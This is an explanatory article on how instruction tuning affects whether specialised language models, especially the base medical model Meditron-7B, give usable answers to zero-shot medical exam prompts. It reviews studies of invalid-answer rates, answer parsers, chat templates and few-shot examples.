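# Why instruction tuning decides whether a specialised language model follows task prompts

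## What is instruction tuning, and what does a model without it do with a prompt?

Instruction tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns to answer requests from examples that pair a request with the desired response. A model without this training is called a base model. It has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and it treats a prompt as the start of a document and adds a likely continuation.

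Users of ChatGPT or Claude rarely encounter a model without instruction tuning, because the leading models of 2026 all have it, followed by the many further rounds of training that Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Whether a model is instruction-tuned matters mainly for open domain models, which are trained, or trained further, on the texts of one field, such as medicine or law, and which an institution can download and run or adapt itself. Some of these never received instruction tuning. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested one of them, Meditron-7B, on the kind of ordinary computer a rural clinic might own. When questions called for yes, no or maybe, 99% of its responses contained none of the three.

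### Continuing a text

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses plain text. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the original. To generate text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. This procedure treats questions like any other sentences. In the training text, a question may come before its answer, another question or an advertisement, and the model learns each pattern in proportion to how often it occurs.

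Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023), in *MEDITRON-70B*, the paper that introduced the Meditron models, give a sample exam question that shows the problem well. It asks which ultrasound finding has the highest association with aneuploidy (an abnormal number of chromosomes) and offers (A) choroid plexus cyst, (B) nuchal translucency, (C) cystic hygroma and (D) single umbilical artery. The expected response is (C). Suppose a base model receives this text and nothing else. The continuations below are invented illustrations, but each would be at home in some real document:

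- "(E) Echogenic bowel (F) None of the above", since lists of options often run on.
- "Question: In which weeks of pregnancy do clinicians measure nuchal translucency?", as in a question bank that prints its key at the back.
- "Aneuploidy is a common cause of early pregnancy loss. Ultrasound markers differ in how much they raise the estimated risk", as in a textbook, with no letter anywhere.

The model may also write "Answer: (C)", because many exam books print the answer under the question. The other three continuations are no worse as next-token predictions.

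*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes several real outputs much like this from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. When asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, GPT-3 produced four lettered options and chose none of them. When given a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story requests, also in French. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour but did not pick among the outputs. They add that GPT-3 does answer the programming question about half the time, so a base model can answer, but unreliably.

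A model without instruction tuning may also answer a prompt and then keep going. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly answered George W. Bush, then continued with unrequested text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar of 2009.

How often base models answer a question depends on what their pretraining text contained. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response had the form of an answer, correct or not, or merely continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time when the prompt was just the question. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the six. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining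 data already included questions joined to their answers. If so, these models had already received something close to instruction tuning. The label "base" is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave, and anyone who plans to use such a model has to test it.

### The usual order of training

Developers of a domain model typically start with someone else's base model and give it continued pretraining, which is more next-token training on domain text. Hernández Cano and colleagues made Meditron this way from Meta's Llama-2. Their corpus held 48.1 billion tokens, nearly all from PubMed papers and abstracts, with some 46,000 clinical guidelines and about 1% general text to limit forgetting. The result is still a base model, since training on medical prose gives it little practice in answering prompts. The developers warned that Meditron is "not yet adapted to deliver this knowledge appropriately,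 safely", and recommended against medical deployment without further alignment to the use case and more testing.

Instruction tuning comes next, if it is done at all. PMC-LLaMA, another medical model, went through both steps. According to *Advancing entity recognition in biomedicine via instruction tuning of large language models* (Keloth, Hu and colleagues, 2024), its developers first trained it on 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 textbooks, and then on medical conversations and question-answer pairs. Keloth and colleagues also tuned their own models. Each of their training examples has an instruction that describes the task (such as finding disease names), an input sentence from a PubMed abstract, and an output that repeats the sentence with tags around the names. If the sentence mentions no disease, the output is the sentence unchanged. Each example therefore specifies both the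 form and the content of the response.

Preference training usually follows instruction tuning. In the classic version, people rank several responses to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. According to Lambert, instruction tuning teaches the format and the basis of instruction following, while preference training mostly shapes style. More recent recipes add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers do not always keep to this order, and some begin a model's medical training after it has learned to follow instructions, which has its own risks.

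### The training objective

Pretraining and instruction tuning use the same kind of loss, the quantity that training drives down. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the pretraining loss is the negative log-likelihood of every token given the tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretraining}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

For instruction tuning, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, write the request as $I_1, \dots, I_m$ and the response as $C_1, \dots, C_n$. The loss is then the negative log-likelihood of the response given the request:

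$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{instruction}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(C_j \mid I_1, \dots, I_m, C_1, \dots, C_{j-1})$$

The sum now runs over the response alone. The request still conditions every prediction, but the model's predictions of the request's own tokens no longer count towards the loss. Suppose that, for the ultrasound question, the base model gives a probability of 0.05 to the token that opens the response "(C) Cystic hygroma". That token adds $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ to the loss. Raising its probability to 0.9 cuts the contribution to about 0.1, and the added probability has to come from alternatives such as "(E)" or "Question:". Over thousands of varied requests, a general update that makes a response the likely text after a request lowers the loss most consistently.

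The evidence suggests that instruction tuning doesn't depend on leaving request tokens out of the loss. Shi and colleagues included them, and in many of their tests the models improved, most of all when the training data paired long requests with short outputs or held few examples. Medical exam questions with one-letter answers would be an extreme case of long requests with short outputs. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models for *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, using 35 combinations of weights for request and response tokens on each of 15 pairings of a model with a dataset. The conventional setting, zero for the request and one for the response, was never the best on average. Equal weights, which amount to the pretraining loss applied to instruction data, were best in one of the 15 pairings.

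Their best settings beat the conventional one by an average of 6.55%, which somewhat overstates the method's benefit because they chose the best settings using the same benchmarks they reported scores on. Still, models learned to follow instructions under a wide range of weightings. In many cases, even training on the requests alone improved instruction following over the base model. Instruction tuning seems to differ from continued pretraining on journal articles mainly in its data, which consists of many requests, each followed by a fitting response.

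### Chat templates

An instruction-tuned model also needs a signal for where the request ends and its response begins. Developers mark this boundary with a chat template, a set of special markers that the software puts around each message. In the widely copied format that Hernández Cano and colleagues used to fine-tune Meditron for particular exams, each message consists of an opening marker, the speaker's role, the text and a closing marker. When a user sends a question, the software adds the opening of the reply and the model continues from there. The model is still continuing a text, but at a point where a response always came next in its tuning data. The closing marker lets it end the response.

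Base models have no such template. Hariprasad's comparison of five models lists a different set of markers for each of the four instruction-tuned ones and "None" for Meditron-7B. Borrowing a template from a related model tends to work badly, because the markers mean little to a model that has not trained on them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish, so the experiments had to use a plain sentence asking for an answer. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), six of eight base models scored zero on a benchmark of tool calls (requests to other software in a fixed format) when run with the templates of their tuned counterparts. A simple wrapper with its own stopping rules was essential for getting scores on that benchmark, but it changed little on a second tool-call benchmark.

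A template written in ordinary English can also hurt a base model's performance. Liu and colleagues tested one that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering. It made the Llama and DeepSeek base models answer more often, but it lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 38.2% with no template to 0.0%. No template suits every base model, so a score of zero may reflect the template rather than the model's ability.

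Lambert includes a small exercise that shows the transition. It trains the base version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on human-written requests and responses, and prints the model's replies to a fixed group of prompts every 50 steps. Before this training, the replies ramble, echo the prompt and contain garbled versions of the template's markers. Hundreds of steps later, the same prompts get short answers that end where they should.

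### Zero-shot prompts and the origin of the method

A zero-shot prompt contains only the request. A few-shot prompt adds a few solved examples, so it resembles a document of questions and answers that a base model can continue by filling in the last answer. Hernández Cano and colleagues relied on this when they tested Meditron straight after continued pretraining. They put three solved examples before each question for the 7-billion-parameter model and five for the 70-billion-parameter model, and used zero-shot prompts only with versions they had fine-tuned.

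Instruction tuning grew out of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot prompting. GPT-3 did much worse without examples in the prompt on tasks such as reading comprehension, and *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) suggested that such prompts look too unlike pretraining text. The team, at Google, rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten phrasings for each, and trained a 137-billion-parameter base model on them to produce FLAN. To check that it had learned more than the training tasks, they tested it on types of task they had left out of training entirely. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both were prompted zero-shot. A version trained on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions did substantially worse, so practice on many tasks could not by itself explain the gain.

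In FLAN, however, instruction tuning hurt performance on unseen task types in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. That result comes from one recipe, built from about forty academic tasks, and developers have since made far smaller instruction-tuned models. Three of the five instruction-tuned models that Hariprasad tested have under 4 billion parameters.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues created InstructGPT by training GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with human-written responses and then applying preference training. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's output over GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They also preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the full-sized GPT-3. These figures reflect the combined effect of instruction tuning and preference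 training, and the test prompts resembled the training prompts, so the results are weaker evidence than FLAN's about unfamiliar tasks.

### Three medical test sets

Much of the medical evidence rests on three sets of questions, which Hernández Cano and colleagues and Hariprasad both used.

| Test set | Source of the questions | Permitted answers | Questions for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing examination | One of four options (a five-option version also exists) | 1,273 |
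| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance examinations | One of four options | 4,183 |
| PubMedQA | Research questions, each with a PubMed abstract | Yes, no or maybe | 500 |

MedQA and MedMCQA mostly test recall and clinical reasoning. PubMedQA includes an abstract as evidence in the prompt, and the model has to determine what that evidence supports. Hariprasad drew 200 questions from each set. Random guessing among the permitted answers would score about 25% on the four-option questions and 33% on PubMedQA. A response that contains no permitted answer scores zero, so a model that keeps continuing the text can score below chance even on material covered at length in its training data.

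## How often does a medical model without instruction tuning fail to give a usable answer?

When Hariprasad tested Meditron-7B, 22.8% of its responses on MedQA, 22.4% on MedMCQA and 99.0% on PubMedQA contained no permitted answer. On the same questions, between 0% and 10.5% of responses from four general-purpose models with instruction tuning were unusable. Meditron's failure rate varied widely even though the three tests set the same kind of task, and much of that variation seems to come from the wording of the prompts, the limit on response length and the program that read the responses.

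### Five models and five wordings

Hariprasad asked every model the 200 questions from each test set in five different wordings, which produced 1,000 responses per model on each test set and 15,000 in all. None of the prompts included solved examples.

The appendix gives shortened versions of the prompts for the multiple-choice questions. "Original" asks the model to choose the correct option and reply with only its letter. "Formal" begins "You are a medical expert" and also asks for only the letter. "Simplified" puts the same request in everyday language, and "Roleplay" casts the model as a physician sitting a licensing exam. "Direct" is the shortest and ends "State only the letter." The methods section describes "Original" as the question exactly as it stands in the dataset and "Direct" as having no explicit instruction, but neither description matches the prompts in the appendix. Every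 prompt shown there asks for an answer, so the study compares ways of asking and has no condition without a request.

The temperature was 0, so the software always picked the most probable next token and the same prompt always gave the same response. This removes a source of noise. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues asked open models identical questions ten times each and found that small models often failed to repeat their answers. Responses were also limited to 10 tokens, which was meant to hold the models to a single letter or word.

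An answer parser then searched each free-text response for the chosen option, using a regular expression (a text-search pattern). For MedQA and MedMCQA, it took the first A, B, C or D that stood alone, and for PubMedQA, the first "yes", "no" or "maybe". If it found none, it marked the response UNKNOWN. The invalid-answer rate is the share of responses marked UNKNOWN.

| Model | Parameters | Instruction tuning | Invalid, MedQA | Invalid, MedMCQA | Invalid, PubMedQA |
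|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2 billion | Yes | 2.1% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 3 billion | Yes | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Phi-3 Mini (Microsoft) | 3.8 billion | Yes | 10.5% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | 7 billion | Yes | 4.7% | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Meditron-7B (EPFL) | 7 billion | No | 22.8% | 22.4% | 99.0% |

Model size doesn't explain the differences in failure rates. Mistral 7B is the largest of the tuned models, but it failed more often than Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 on every test set. Instruction tuning doesn't guarantee a usable answer either. Phi-3 Mini failed to give one about one time in ten on MedQA, though it never failed on PubMedQA. Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 were trained on a wider variety of instruction formats than Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the training data.

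### Unusable answers and wrong answers

A model can lose a mark because its response contains no readable answer, or because the answer is readable and wrong. Accuracy over all responses is the product of two shares:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{all}}}_{\text{mean accuracy}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{valid}}{\text{all}}}_{\text{valid share}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{valid}}}_{\text{accuracy among valid answers}}$$

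The next table applies this to MedQA, using Hariprasad's accuracies for the five wordings. Mean accuracy is the average of these five, the valid share is 100% minus the invalid-answer rate, and the last column is mean accuracy divided by valid share. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Original | Formal | Simplified | Roleplay | Direct | Mean accuracy | Valid share | Accuracy among valid answers |
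|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 | 45.7 | 99.2 | 46.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5 | 41.5 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 50.5 | 42.9 | 95.3 | 45.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 44.5 | 44.5 | 42.5 | 26.5 | 48.0 | 41.2 | 89.5 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 37.0 | 97.9 | 37.8 |
| Meditron-7B | 4.0 | 26.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 23.7 | 77.2 | 30.7 |

Comparing Phi-3 Mini with Llama 3.2 shows why it is useful to separate unreadable answers from wrong ones. Llama's mean accuracy is 4.5 points higher, but both models get 46% of their readable answers right. Phi-3 Mini trails only because it more often fails to produce an answer the parser can read.

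Meditron's deficit has a different make-up. It trails Llama 3.2 by 22.0 points. If its valid share rose to Llama's 99.2% and its readable answers stayed as accurate as they were, it would score about 30.5%, a gain of 6.8 points. If it kept its valid share and its readable answers became as accurate as Llama's, it would gain 11.9 points. The two improvements overlap, since more valid answers are worth more when more of them are right. Splitting the overlap evenly gives

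$$(0.992 - 0.772) \times \frac{0.461 + 0.307}{2} + (0.461 - 0.307) \times \frac{0.992 + 0.772}{2} \approx 0.084 + 0.136.$$

About 8 of the 22 points are therefore due to form and about 14 to wrong answers. The split is nearly the same on MedMCQA, where Meditron's mean accuracy is 26.0% and Llama's is 51.9%. Form accounts for about 9 of the 26 points between them.

Meditron's low score on PubMedQA is almost entirely due to the form of its answers. Only 10 of its 1,000 responses contained "yes", "no" or "maybe", and 4 of those were correct, giving a mean accuracy of 0.4% against Llama's 59.3%. If all 10 had been correct, Meditron would still have scored only 1%.

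Meditron's 30.7% accuracy on MedQA is weak evidence that its readable answers reflect any medical knowledge. Guessing would average 25%, and the 772 readable answers come from only 200 questions, each asked in five wordings. Answers to different wordings of the same question are not independent, so the number of questions is the safer sample size. Random guessing on 200 four-option questions would score between about 19% and 31% in 95% of trials, and Meditron's score is at the upper edge of that range.

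Hariprasad describes Meditron as a model with substantial medical knowledge that it cannot deliver in the required form, and concludes that domain knowledge and instruction following are separate requirements. The experiment measures only whether Meditron can deliver answers in that form. The evidence for its medical knowledge comes from its training corpus and its developers' tests, which included solved examples in the prompt.

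### Most of the multiple-choice failures came from one wording

Meditron's accuracy on MedQA was 4.0% with the "Original" wording and between 26.5% and 30.5% with the other four wordings. On MedMCQA, it was also 4.0% with "Original" and between 29.5% and 33.5% with the others. Because 4% is far below what random guessing would score, wrong answers alone are unlikely to explain it, and most of the responses to "Original" must have contained no readable answer.

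Going by the published figures, one prompt wording, "Original", probably produced about three quarters of Meditron's 228 unreadable responses. With that wording, Meditron got 8 of 200 MedQA questions right. If its readable answers were about as accurate as with the other wordings, roughly 31%, then about 26 responses were readable and 174 were not. The other four wordings produced the remaining 54 or so, which puts their invalid-answer rate at about 7%, compared with roughly 87% for "Original". A clinic would normally build a single prompt into its software, and the overall rate of 22.8% describes neither kind of prompt well.

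The prompts hardly differ enough in meaning to explain such a gap. "Original" and "Simplified" both list the four letters and ask for just one. A likelier cause is that when a base model runs at temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable next token, so a small shift in the model's predictions can change its score a lot. Suppose that after one prompt the most probable next token is a letter, with a probability of 0.30, and a line break is second with 0.28 (these numbers are invented). A slight change of wording can reverse that order and change the output on nearly every question.

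Prompt wording also affects models with instruction tuning. *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (2024) collected prompts from doctors and found that the performance of seven instruction-tuned models varied substantially with the phrasing. In Hariprasad's results, Phi-3 Mini dropped from 48.0% on MedQA with the "Direct" prompt to 26.5% with the "Roleplay" prompt. Hariprasad attributes this drop to the model having to simulate a physician while reasoning about a medical question, and advises against roleplay prompts in healthcare.

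Unreadable responses may better explain Phi-3 Mini's results. If its readable answers were equally accurate with every prompt wording, "Roleplay" accounts for about 85 of its 105 unreadable MedQA responses. In the appendix's example, Phi-3 Mini answers the roleplay prompt with a full sentence, which the ten-token limit cuts off at "The correct answer is A: Inferior v". It answers the "Direct" prompt with the single letter B. A slightly longer opening to the roleplay answer would have reached the limit before any letter appeared. The advice is also too broad, since "Roleplay" gave Llama 3.2 its best PubMedQA score, 65.0%, and Meditron its best MedMCQA score. "Formal" also assigns a persona, and Phi-3 Mini did as well with it as with "Original".

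### What the parser accepted as an answer

The consistency figures raise a more serious doubt about Meditron's readable answers. Hariprasad measures consistency for each question as the share of responses to the five wordings that match the most frequent answer, so five identical responses score 1.0. According to the methods section, this calculation includes UNKNOWN responses. Meditron's PubMedQA responses were UNKNOWN 990 times in 1,000, so its average consistency should be at least 0.99, but the paper reports 0.010.

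That number makes sense if the calculation left UNKNOWN responses out of the vote but still divided by five. Each of the ten readable answers would then add 0.2 to the score of its question, and ten times 0.2 over 200 questions is exactly 0.010. The reported accuracy by majority vote fits as well. It is 2.0%, or 4 questions of 200, and Meditron gave exactly 4 correct responses. If UNKNOWN had taken part in the vote, it would have won on nearly every question. (The paper also states that "99 of 100 responses were invalid" on PubMedQA, where the design implies 990 of 1,000. The percentage is the same, so this is probably a slip of the pen.)

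Meditron failed to answer more often than the other models, but its readable answers were by far the most consistent across different wordings of a question. Its consistency score of 0.761 on MedQA corresponds to 761 responses that match the majority answer to their question, and the parser found an answer in only 772 of its responses. So 98.6% of Meditron's readable answers agree with the majority, compared with 78% for Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 Mini, 84% for Mistral 7B and 91% for Gemma 2. On MedMCQA, 762 of Meditron's 776 readable answers agree with the majority.

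The same arithmetic supports the estimate for the "Original" wording. Meditron gave five matching readable answers on 20 MedQA questions. The whole set contained only 11 stray answers, so at most 31 questions can have had five readable responses, and at least 169 must have had one or more unreadable ones. A single wording that failed on about 174 questions would produce this pattern.

The base model may have been so steady despite its weak score because it consistently favoured a particular answer to each question, and many of those answers were wrong. A simpler possibility is that the parser extracted the same letter almost every time, whatever the question. The parser accepted any "A" that stood alone, so it would record option A for a continuation such as "A 45-year-old man presents with" (an invented example, but typical of exam prose). It would do the same for a response that began to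 copy out the list of options. The model itself may also have been more likely to produce one letter after a prompt about letters.

A model that always answered with the same letter would score the share of questions for which that letter is the correct answer. On MedQA, Meditron's best accuracy with any prompt wording was 30.5%, and its majority-vote accuracy was 30.0%. Both results would be expected if Meditron always gave one letter and that letter was correct for about 60 of the 200 questions. Hariprasad has released the scored data, so counting Meditron's answers by letter would show whether it did this.

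If this explanation is right, the 22.8% understates how often Meditron failed to answer. Accidental matches are much less likely on PubMedQA, because "yes" and "maybe" seldom occur in the first ten tokens of medical prose. "No" is common in research abstracts, but evidently didn't occur often either. The jump from 22.8% to 99.0% may therefore have little to do with the difficulty of the two tasks. Meditron may have continued the text in both, and on MedQA its continuations happened to contain something that looked like an answer.

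A short token limit, by contrast, can overstate the failure rate. A response that restates the question or opens with a polite sentence counts as a failure to follow instructions, even if the answer would have come in the next line. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 2,048 tokens when testing 172 open models on medical exams. Its parser first searches for an explicit phrase such as "The answer is B" and uses the first valid letter only if it finds none. This handles long responses much better, though the parser could still mistake the article "A" for an option when it uses the first valid letter.

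The choice of parser can change a finding even with more capable models. In *MeditronFO* (2026), medical fine-tuning raised OLMo-2-32B's score by 4.92 points under a strict parser but by only 1.66 under a more lenient one, because the untuned version had given more answers in a form the strict parser rejected. Constrained decoding, which restricts the model to permitted answers, would eliminate invalid answers but would not ensure that the chosen answers were correct.

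### Differences other than instruction tuning

Meditron differs from the four other models in its base model as well as its lack of instruction tuning. It builds on Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, while Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 belong to later generations with better general abilities. Some of the 14 points that Meditron loses through wrong answers on MedQA could be due to the older base model. The base model's age may have less effect on the invalid-answer rate, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of missing instruction tuning.

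A cleaner test would keep the base model fixed and change only the later training. Llama-2-7B comes in a plain version and an instruction-tuned chat version, and either would have been a closer comparison for Meditron than a model from another family. OpenMeditron, the initiative behind later Meditron models, has since trained one on the 2-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 2, and that model could be compared with Gemma 2 itself.

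The software may also have handicapped Meditron. All five models ran through Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. Its default Meditron package wraps each prompt in chat-template markers and adds a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, which describes an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". If the study used this package, Meditron received a chat template even though Hariprasad's list has "None" for it, and the description of detailed answers conflicted with the ten-token limit. The package also stores the model's parameters at a reduced precision of 4 bits each.

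Bi and colleagues gave every model its own native template because, they argue, a foreign template penalises a model for a formatting mismatch unrelated to its medical ability. Meditron has no native template, so plain text would have been the fair choice. It is uncertain whether plain text would have helped. Without markers, the prompt looks more like a document, which suits a base model, but nothing signals that an answer should follow.

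These objections weaken the causal claim more than the practical one. Someone who installs Meditron the easiest way and asks it a yes-or-no question will probably, like Hariprasad, get no usable answer. It is harder to tell from this comparison how much of that failure instruction tuning alone would have prevented.

### A second measurement, in Spanish

The same model also had a high failure rate in an independent test. In *PeruMedQA*, Carrillo-Larco, Lovón Melgarejo and colleagues (2025) gave ten medical models 8,380 questions from Peruvian specialty exams. They prompted each model in Spanish, without solved examples, to work through the question internally and then write "Respuesta final:" (final answer) followed by one of five letters.

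Meditron-7B gave no valid answer to 5,562 of the questions, or 66.4%. Rates for the nine other models ranged from 0% to 9.0%. Invalid responses included explanations without a letter and letters, such as K, that were not among the options. Carrillo-Larco and colleagues attribute such failures to smaller and older models. Size doesn't explain Meditron's rate, because two other models with 7 billion parameters, BioMistral-7B-DARE and OctoMed-7B, gave no valid answer to only 0.9% and 0.2% of the questions. MediPhi-Instruct, with 3.8 billion parameters, gave no valid answer to only 4 questions.

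This comparison improves on Hariprasad's in one respect. All ten models specialise in medicine, so it shows that medical training alone doesn't make a model unable to answer. But the models come from different years and base models, and Spanish questions are harder for a model whose medical corpus came mostly from PubMed. The 66.4% is best taken as confirmation that Meditron often fails without examples in the prompt, and it can't be averaged with the figures for English questions.

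In the Peruvian pathology results, Meditron gave a valid answer to 231 of 600 questions and got 46 of them right. That is 20% of its valid answers, about what guessing among five options would yield. Carrillo-Larco and colleagues calculate accuracy this way, dividing by the number of valid answers, whereas Hariprasad divides by the number of questions, which would give Meditron 7.7%. Both methods are reasonable, but a reader who sees only one percentage can't tell whether a model failed to answer or answered badly. Reporting the share of valid answers alongside the accuracy solves this.

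### Consistent but wrong answers

A model that always replies in the right form can still be unsafe. Gemma 2 is the clearest case in Hariprasad's study. It had the lowest invalid-answer rate on MedMCQA and one of the lowest on MedQA, and it was the most consistent of the four tuned models on all three test sets. Yet on 77 of the 200 MedQA questions (38.5%), it gave the same wrong answer with all five wordings.

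One of these questions describes a 38-year-old woman whose chest pain wakes her at night and passes within 15 minutes. Her symptoms suggest Prinzmetal angina, a spasm of the coronary arteries, and the correct answer is isosorbide dinitrate, a drug that widens blood vessels. Gemma 2 chose propranolol every time, although beta-blockers like propranolol are not the treatment for this condition.

Hariprasad worries that a doctor might check the model by rephrasing a question and take a repeated answer as a sign of confidence. This check would not have helped with Gemma 2, whose answers were no more likely to be right when they agreed across wordings. It gave the same answer to every wording of 127 MedQA questions and was right on 50, or 39%. On the 73 questions where its answers varied or were partly unreadable, the majority answer was right 30 times, or 41%.

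The cause is unclear. Hariprasad notes that Gemma 2's developers trained the 2-billion-parameter version to imitate a larger model, and suggests it may have inherited that model's errors. A bias towards certain option letters would also produce consistent answers, as it might for Meditron. The five wordings all kept the options in the same order. Changing the order would help distinguish these explanations, because a model biased towards the letter D will keep choosing D when a different drug is listed beside it.

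*CAT* (2025), a framework from IBM, evaluates accuracy and consistency together on multiple-choice tests, and its developers applied it to eight models, some general and some domain-specific. Medical evaluations should also report the invalid-answer rate, because invalid answers and wrong answers need different safeguards. Software can detect a response with no permitted answer and pass the question to a person. But a format check would have missed all 77 of Gemma 2's repeated errors, because each contained a permitted letter.

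## Do examples in the prompt make up for missing instruction tuning?

Solved examples can get a base model to answer in the required form, at least when the task has a short list of permitted answers. In one test of BioMedLM, a medical model without instruction tuning, two examples raised the share of usable answers about single sentences from 40% to 92%. Another team gave the same model eight examples of a different task and got nothing usable. Examples also improve the form of an answer more than its accuracy, and they help little with open-ended tasks such as summarising.

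### Why examples help a base model

In *MEDEVAL*, He, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked models whether a sentence from a radiology report describes a normal or an abnormal finding. Their few-shot prompt explains the task and gives two examples, each with a sentence after "Sentence:" and the answer after "Label:". The new sentence follows in the same layout, and the prompt ends after its "Label:".

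Both finished entries have a single word after "Label:", either "normal" or "abnormal", so a base model that continues the pattern will probably write one of the two. The examples show the permitted answers, where the answer goes and how long it is. Without them, BioMedLM has only the instruction. When He and colleagues gave it the sentence "median sternotomy wires appear intact" and the word "Label:", it repeated the sentence.

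Min and colleagues found that models mainly pick up the style and format of examples and depend less on whether their content is true (cited in Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*). This may explain how examples can correct the form of a model's answers but leave many of them wrong.

### Two studies of BioMedLM

He and colleagues compared ten models. They fine-tuned six of them on each task; these were small BERT-type models, which classify text instead of generating it. They prompted the other four (GPT-3, ChatGPT, Vicuna-7B and BioMedLM) without fine-tuning them. BioMedLM, trained only on biomedical papers and abstracts, was the smallest of the four, with 2.7 billion parameters, and the only one without instruction tuning.

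He and colleagues counted a response as usable if it contained a relevant prediction, such as exactly one of "normal" and "abnormal". When BioMedLM had to assign diagnostic codes to whole reports, the share of its responses that were usable rose from 1% without examples to 85% with them. They conclude that instruction tuning is crucial in healthcare, and their abstract stresses its importance for few-shot use, but their figures support this better for zero-shot prompts. With two examples, BioMedLM correctly labelled 79.1% of chest sentences as normal or abnormal, against 80.7% for the larger, instruction-tuned Vicuna-7B. For other parts of the body, the scores were 76.4% and 81.7%.

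BioMedLM's zero-shot accuracy on the two sentence tasks averages about 50%, although only 40% of its responses were usable. He and colleagues therefore can't have marked every unusable response as wrong, so these figures overstate how often a user would get a correct answer.

The other sentence task, spotting ambiguous wording, shows that a high usable share can mean little. With examples, BioMedLM scored 68.0% on both chest sentences and the rest, beating ChatGPT on both. But Llama 2 and its chat version have identical scores, 28.64% on chest sentences and 6.79% on the rest. Both models probably received credit for the same label on every sentence. If so, always choosing the opposite label would score 71.4% and 93.2%, better than BioMedLM.

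Adding examples to the prompt lowered BioMedLM's score on summarising reports from 17.7 to 12.2 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A summary has no fixed set of answers for the examples to show, so the model can copy their layout and still get the content wrong.

*Leveraging pre-trained language models for mining microbiome-disease relationships* (Karkera, Acharya and Palaniappan, 2023) reports a worse result from BioMedLM, even on a task with fixed labels. Each prompt contained a passage from a scientific paper, and the model had to label the relationship between a microbe and a disease as "positive", "negative", "relate" (a link of unspecified direction) or "NA" (no link). The few-shot prompt added a description of the task and two examples of each label.

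BioMedLM and BioGPT, a medical model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced no sensible output without examples and "no tangible outputs" with them, according to Karkera and colleagues. GPT-3 used only the four labels even without examples, though it varied their capitalisation. Examples raised its accuracy from 0.48 to 0.57. Karkera and colleagues name text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version, as the most capable GPT-3 model available. If they used it for these tests, they compared one very large tuned model with two small untuned ones.

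The two studies are hard to reconcile because Karkera and colleagues give no counts and don't define what counts as a sensible output. Their task was also harder to infer from examples, because "positive" meant that a microbe worsens a disease or becomes more common with it, which conflicts with the word's everyday sense. Eight passages with questions could also fill most of the 1,024 tokens that BioMedLM can read at once, whereas He and colleagues needed only two short sentences.

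Karkera and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the task, using 1,100 labelled sentences. They trained on four fifths of the sentences and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing.

| Model | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, eight examples | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.814 |
| BioMedLM | No sensible output | No usable output | 0.806 |
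| BioGPT | No sensible output | No usable output | 0.732 |

After training on about 880 sentences, BioMedLM scored within a point of GPT-3, a model some 65 times its size. Its earlier failure to answer therefore didn't mean that it couldn't learn the task. Fine-tuning taught it the labels and their meanings as well as the format, so its score doesn't show that it already had the knowledge to answer correctly. An ordinary BERT model with no biomedical pretraining reached 0.733, slightly more than BioGPT, so a model can learn much of the task from the labelled sentences alone.

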